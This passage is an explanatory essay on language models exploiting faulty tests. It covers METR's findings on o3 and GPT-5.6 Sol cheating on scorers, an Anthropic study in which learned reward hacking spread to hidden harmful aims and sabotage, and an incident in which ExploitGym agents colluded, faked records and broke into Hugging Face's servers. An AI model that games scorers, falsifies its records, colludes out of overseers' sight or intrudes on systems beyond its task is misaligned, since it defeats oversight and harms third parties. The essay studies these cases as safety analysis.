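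Weak checking could also have hurt the models earlier, during training. If companies train models mainly on problems with quick, reliable checks, the models will get a lot of practice at improving a score but little at deciding that a whole project needs restarting. This explanation fits the results, but neither study tested it. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge of research quality could lead to rapid progress through reinforcement learning.

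The mathematical results fit this explanation, since those problems can take as much creativity as AI research but have a fixed statement and often a computer-checked proof. However, they came from a different and probably stronger model, so the comparison is not fair. A closer comparison is Anthropic's experiment on training strong models with weak models' labels, where Claude agents far outperformed human researchers. That was also an open research problem, but it had an automatic score. The agents' improvement did not carry over to production models, which the score had not measured.

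## Language models that exploit faulty tests, 2024–2026

A faulty test can teach a model to cheat, whereas a weak one may teach it very little. Any solution that passes a faulty test earns the same reward as an honest one. If a model cheats more often than it solves the problem, training strengthens cheating more than programming. If the task is impossible, every rewarded attempt is a cheat. DeepSeek's formula makes this worse because it gives the most weight to a single success among many failures.

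The boat that circled in the lagoon and the program that deleted its answer files were earlier cases of reward hacking. Unlike those systems, language models can discuss the task in plain English, so researchers can ask a model whether its solution was what the user wanted.

### Cheating on METR's tests

In 2025, METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, caught OpenAI's model o3 exploiting the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks. In a larger set of general software tasks, it caught o3 doing so in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%). METR suggested that o3 cheated more on the research tasks partly because the model could read the code that scored them.

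One research task was to make a piece of numerical code run faster. In one attempt, o3's program found the correct answer that the scoring code had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. On another task, to speed up a program for training language models, o3 cheated in all 21 attempts.

When METR asked o3 afterwards whether its solution matched the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times. Telling it beforehand to use only the intended methods made little difference. Its answers rule out the most innocent explanation, that o3 could not tell what the user wanted, but a model's answer to a later question doesn't show what led it to cheat.

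### How rewarded cheating spreads

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model which learns to cheat on programming tests can start misbehaving in other ways. They further trained a base model on documents describing ways to cheat. Then they used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks they knew were vulnerable to these cheats. One cheat was to end the program before any test could fail, using the signal that normally means success.

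The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to do worse on every measure of misalignment the researchers used. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned privately about harmful aims in about half of its answers while presenting itself as well-meaning. They also asked it to help write software for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. The training had not rewarded either behaviour. Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still often misbehaved when working as an agent.

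This resembles what happened to GPT-4o after training on insecure code, except that here the model produced the bad answers itself and was rewarded when they passed the faulty tests.

In one version of the task instructions, MacDiarmid and colleagues then told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting and would help them understand their tests. It still cheated almost every time, but the other kinds of misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This is probably because a model that cheats with permission is learning to obey its user rather than to disregard the user's wishes in general. The technique, known as *inoculation prompting*, does not repair the tests, so high scores on them are still no evidence of competence.

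The researchers had chosen vulnerable tasks and taught the model the cheats in advance, so their experiment shows that this kind of spread can happen in realistic training, but not how often it does. It also complicates the claim about instructions, because one sentence of instruction greatly changed what the model became, even though neither version of the instructions mentioned sabotage or hidden aims.

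### Eleven hours or 270

Cheating also makes it hard to measure a model's ability. METR summarises that ability by the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tests include over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

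When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate work that contained code for revealing the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

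The estimate of its time horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at the longest tasks, solves 4 honestly, cheats on 10 and fails 6. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating. Only counting cheating as success puts the model above 50% at that length. Discarding attempts also leaves fewer results, and METR had no data left for several informative long tasks.

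None of the three rules measures how able a model is. Counting cheats as failures can underestimate a model that might have been able to do the task honestly, and counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test results and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, so this test contributed little to its judgement of the model's ability. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so two laboratories could get different scores for the same model without either making a mistake.

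### Tests that reject correct work

Some faulty tests make models look worse than they are. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI released it in 2024 after paying software developers to check the problems and remove the unfair ones. In February 2026 the company published an audit of 138 problems that its models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. For instance, a test may require a function name that isn't in the problem's description.

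That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the problems its models usually solved. A model that scored above 84% would have had to pass some of the faulty tests, either by luck or because it had been trained on the answers. The audit found some of the problems in leading models' training text, which is evidence for the second explanation. OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure of coding ability and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but a later audit found many faulty tasks in that benchmark too.

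When a test used in training rejects correct work, honest solutions earn no reward, and if the test also has a loophole, the model can earn the reward only by cheating. The agents in the best-known incident of 2026 were working on many tasks that had no honest solution.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how good its models were at attacking software. In ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the *flag*. The instructions said that the agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access.

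ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw could not be used to reach the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any of the company's models before the incident.

The agents could all install software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another there. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

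The agents worked together although nobody had asked them to. They divided the work, set up personal mailboxes, and developed rules for asking others to wait or for vetoing a plan. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the task but might produce information for the rest.

Within hours, the models had found a way to work out the flag for any task without using the intended flaw. They could have submitted those flags and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained improperly. After that, they mostly tried to get round this check. They tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, to learn how the scorer worked, and to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the records examined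 contained faked results, although all the fakes the investigators found were small trials.

OpenAI had never switched on any such check. Its version of the scorer used only the flag, so the agents spent days trying to fool a check that was not running, and their scores did not improve.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this project. The agents were looking for records there that would show how the scorer worked. By 11 July, about 700 of them had joined in. They gained control of some of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

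### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main aim of the attack was to understand the scorer, and that stealing answers came second. They looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The primary motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. These motives are hard to separate, since an agent might want a record of an earlier attempt either to understand the scorer or to find a solution.

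Many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This contradicts the claim in an early Fortune article (2026) that the AI did not know it was hacking, though not the article's other claim, that it was just completing a task. A few agents refused to take part. Others objected to details. One proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a dataset, and another vetoed it as manipulation, though both were already using systems without permission. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

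The second half of Fortune's reading is harder to dismiss. One of the investigators published an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a reader suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. This explains the agents' preoccupation with the scorer better than it explains why some agents gave up their own chances in order to help others, although agents trained to collaborate might keep collaborating even where nobody wanted it.

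The three investigators had far too much evidence to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased research model. The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The broad sequence of events is more certain because OpenAI's own investigation and Hugging Face's disclosure agree with it.

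The independent investigation did not cover how the agents acquired these habits, but OpenAI's technical report contains some evidence from their training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a test website with a particular time of last update, which the website gave it no way to set. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. Another agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this sort of behaviour, and data sharing between agents that were supposed to be separate, became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

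OpenAI says only that the rewards may have contributed to the attack. This caution is appropriate because the company has not trained the same model without them. OpenAI also points out that users sometimes want a model to find a shortcut, so designers can't penalise every unexpected solution.

### Whether the agents did what people told them

A defender of the instruction claim can find a human error behind every step of this incident. OpenAI included impossible tasks, connected supposedly isolated agents to a shared service and gave them the same password for it. The monitoring software it used on many other projects was not running on these tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A team had noticed the messages in late May, and in late June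 staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, also stresses gaps in monitoring and governance.

OpenAI's later experiments also support the defender, because what people told the agents mattered a great deal. When OpenAI ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software it uses in its public products, the agents' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

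Critics can answer by pointing to the instructions OpenAI did give, which told each agent to use one particular flaw in one particular program. Hundreds of agents attacked another company instead, and OpenAI itself describes the result as "dangerous actions that no human directed". This is a clear counterexample to the claim that "a machine does only what people told it to do", if those words have their ordinary meaning.

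The defender's best reply is that a trained system's real instructions are its rewards, not the accompanying text. This describes o3 well, since it ignored the request and pursued the score, and it also describes the agent that changed the time on the post. It fits the July attack less well, because those agents already had what they needed for a perfect score. They kept going because they had read a paper about a different version of the scorer and formed a false belief about the one they faced. OpenAI had not given them that belief or rewarded them for acting on it in these tests.

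The defender can still say, probably correctly, that the training, the paper and the faulty tasks together caused the attack, and that people were responsible for all of them. But causing something is different from instructing someone to do it. A teacher who sets an exam that is too hard and leaves the room helps to cause the cheating that follows, without having told her pupils to cheat.

The instruction claim therefore fails here as a way to predict the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who had read every instruction OpenAI wrote would not have expected it, but the agents' messages in May and June might well have led them to expect something like it.

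### Responsibility and testing

OpenAI is responsible on either reading. If the attack was a chain of human errors, the company is responsible as any firm is for careless engineering. If no designer foresaw or wanted the attack, OpenAI still built and ran the agents and had warning of their behavior, and people similarly hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite he didn't intend, especially if the dog has bitten before.

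The two readings differ on how much a developer has to do. On the defender's view, developers should find and correct the faults. They should confirm that each task has a solution, keep the scoring code out of the model's reach and read a sample of the solutions that pass. Some of this would have been easy, since ExploitGym's creators had already warned that many tasks might be impossible. OpenAI says it now also rewards models for reporting that a task is broken, which gives them an honest way to succeed when a task is impossible.

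Critics argue that correcting known faults is not enough, because a capable search will find unlisted ones. The agents in July used several previously unknown software flaws. Developers therefore have to assume that some fault remains and treat testing a capable model as hazardous in itself. OpenAI had left out its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Blocking dangerous actions would have spoiled that measurement, but the company could have monitored for them without affecting it. OpenAI estimates that its existing monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

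The critics have the stronger argument about testing. SWE-bench Verified also supports them, because paid experts had checked its problems and still missed dozens of faults. But if the critics are right, it is harder to know when a fix has worked. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to establish, after incidents like this, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

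Monitoring can also mislead if developers train a model until the monitor stops finding anything. Ofria's self-copying programs passed his test by behaving differently when they met its inputs. Two weeks before the attack, METR raised a similar worry, saying it could become more concerned if a model later than GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to misbehave much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. It found Sol's open cheating fairly reassuring because a company able to detect small misbehaviour would probably detect worse, and it credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal use of the model. Nobody had switched the monitors on for the July tests, but METR's worry about later models still applies.
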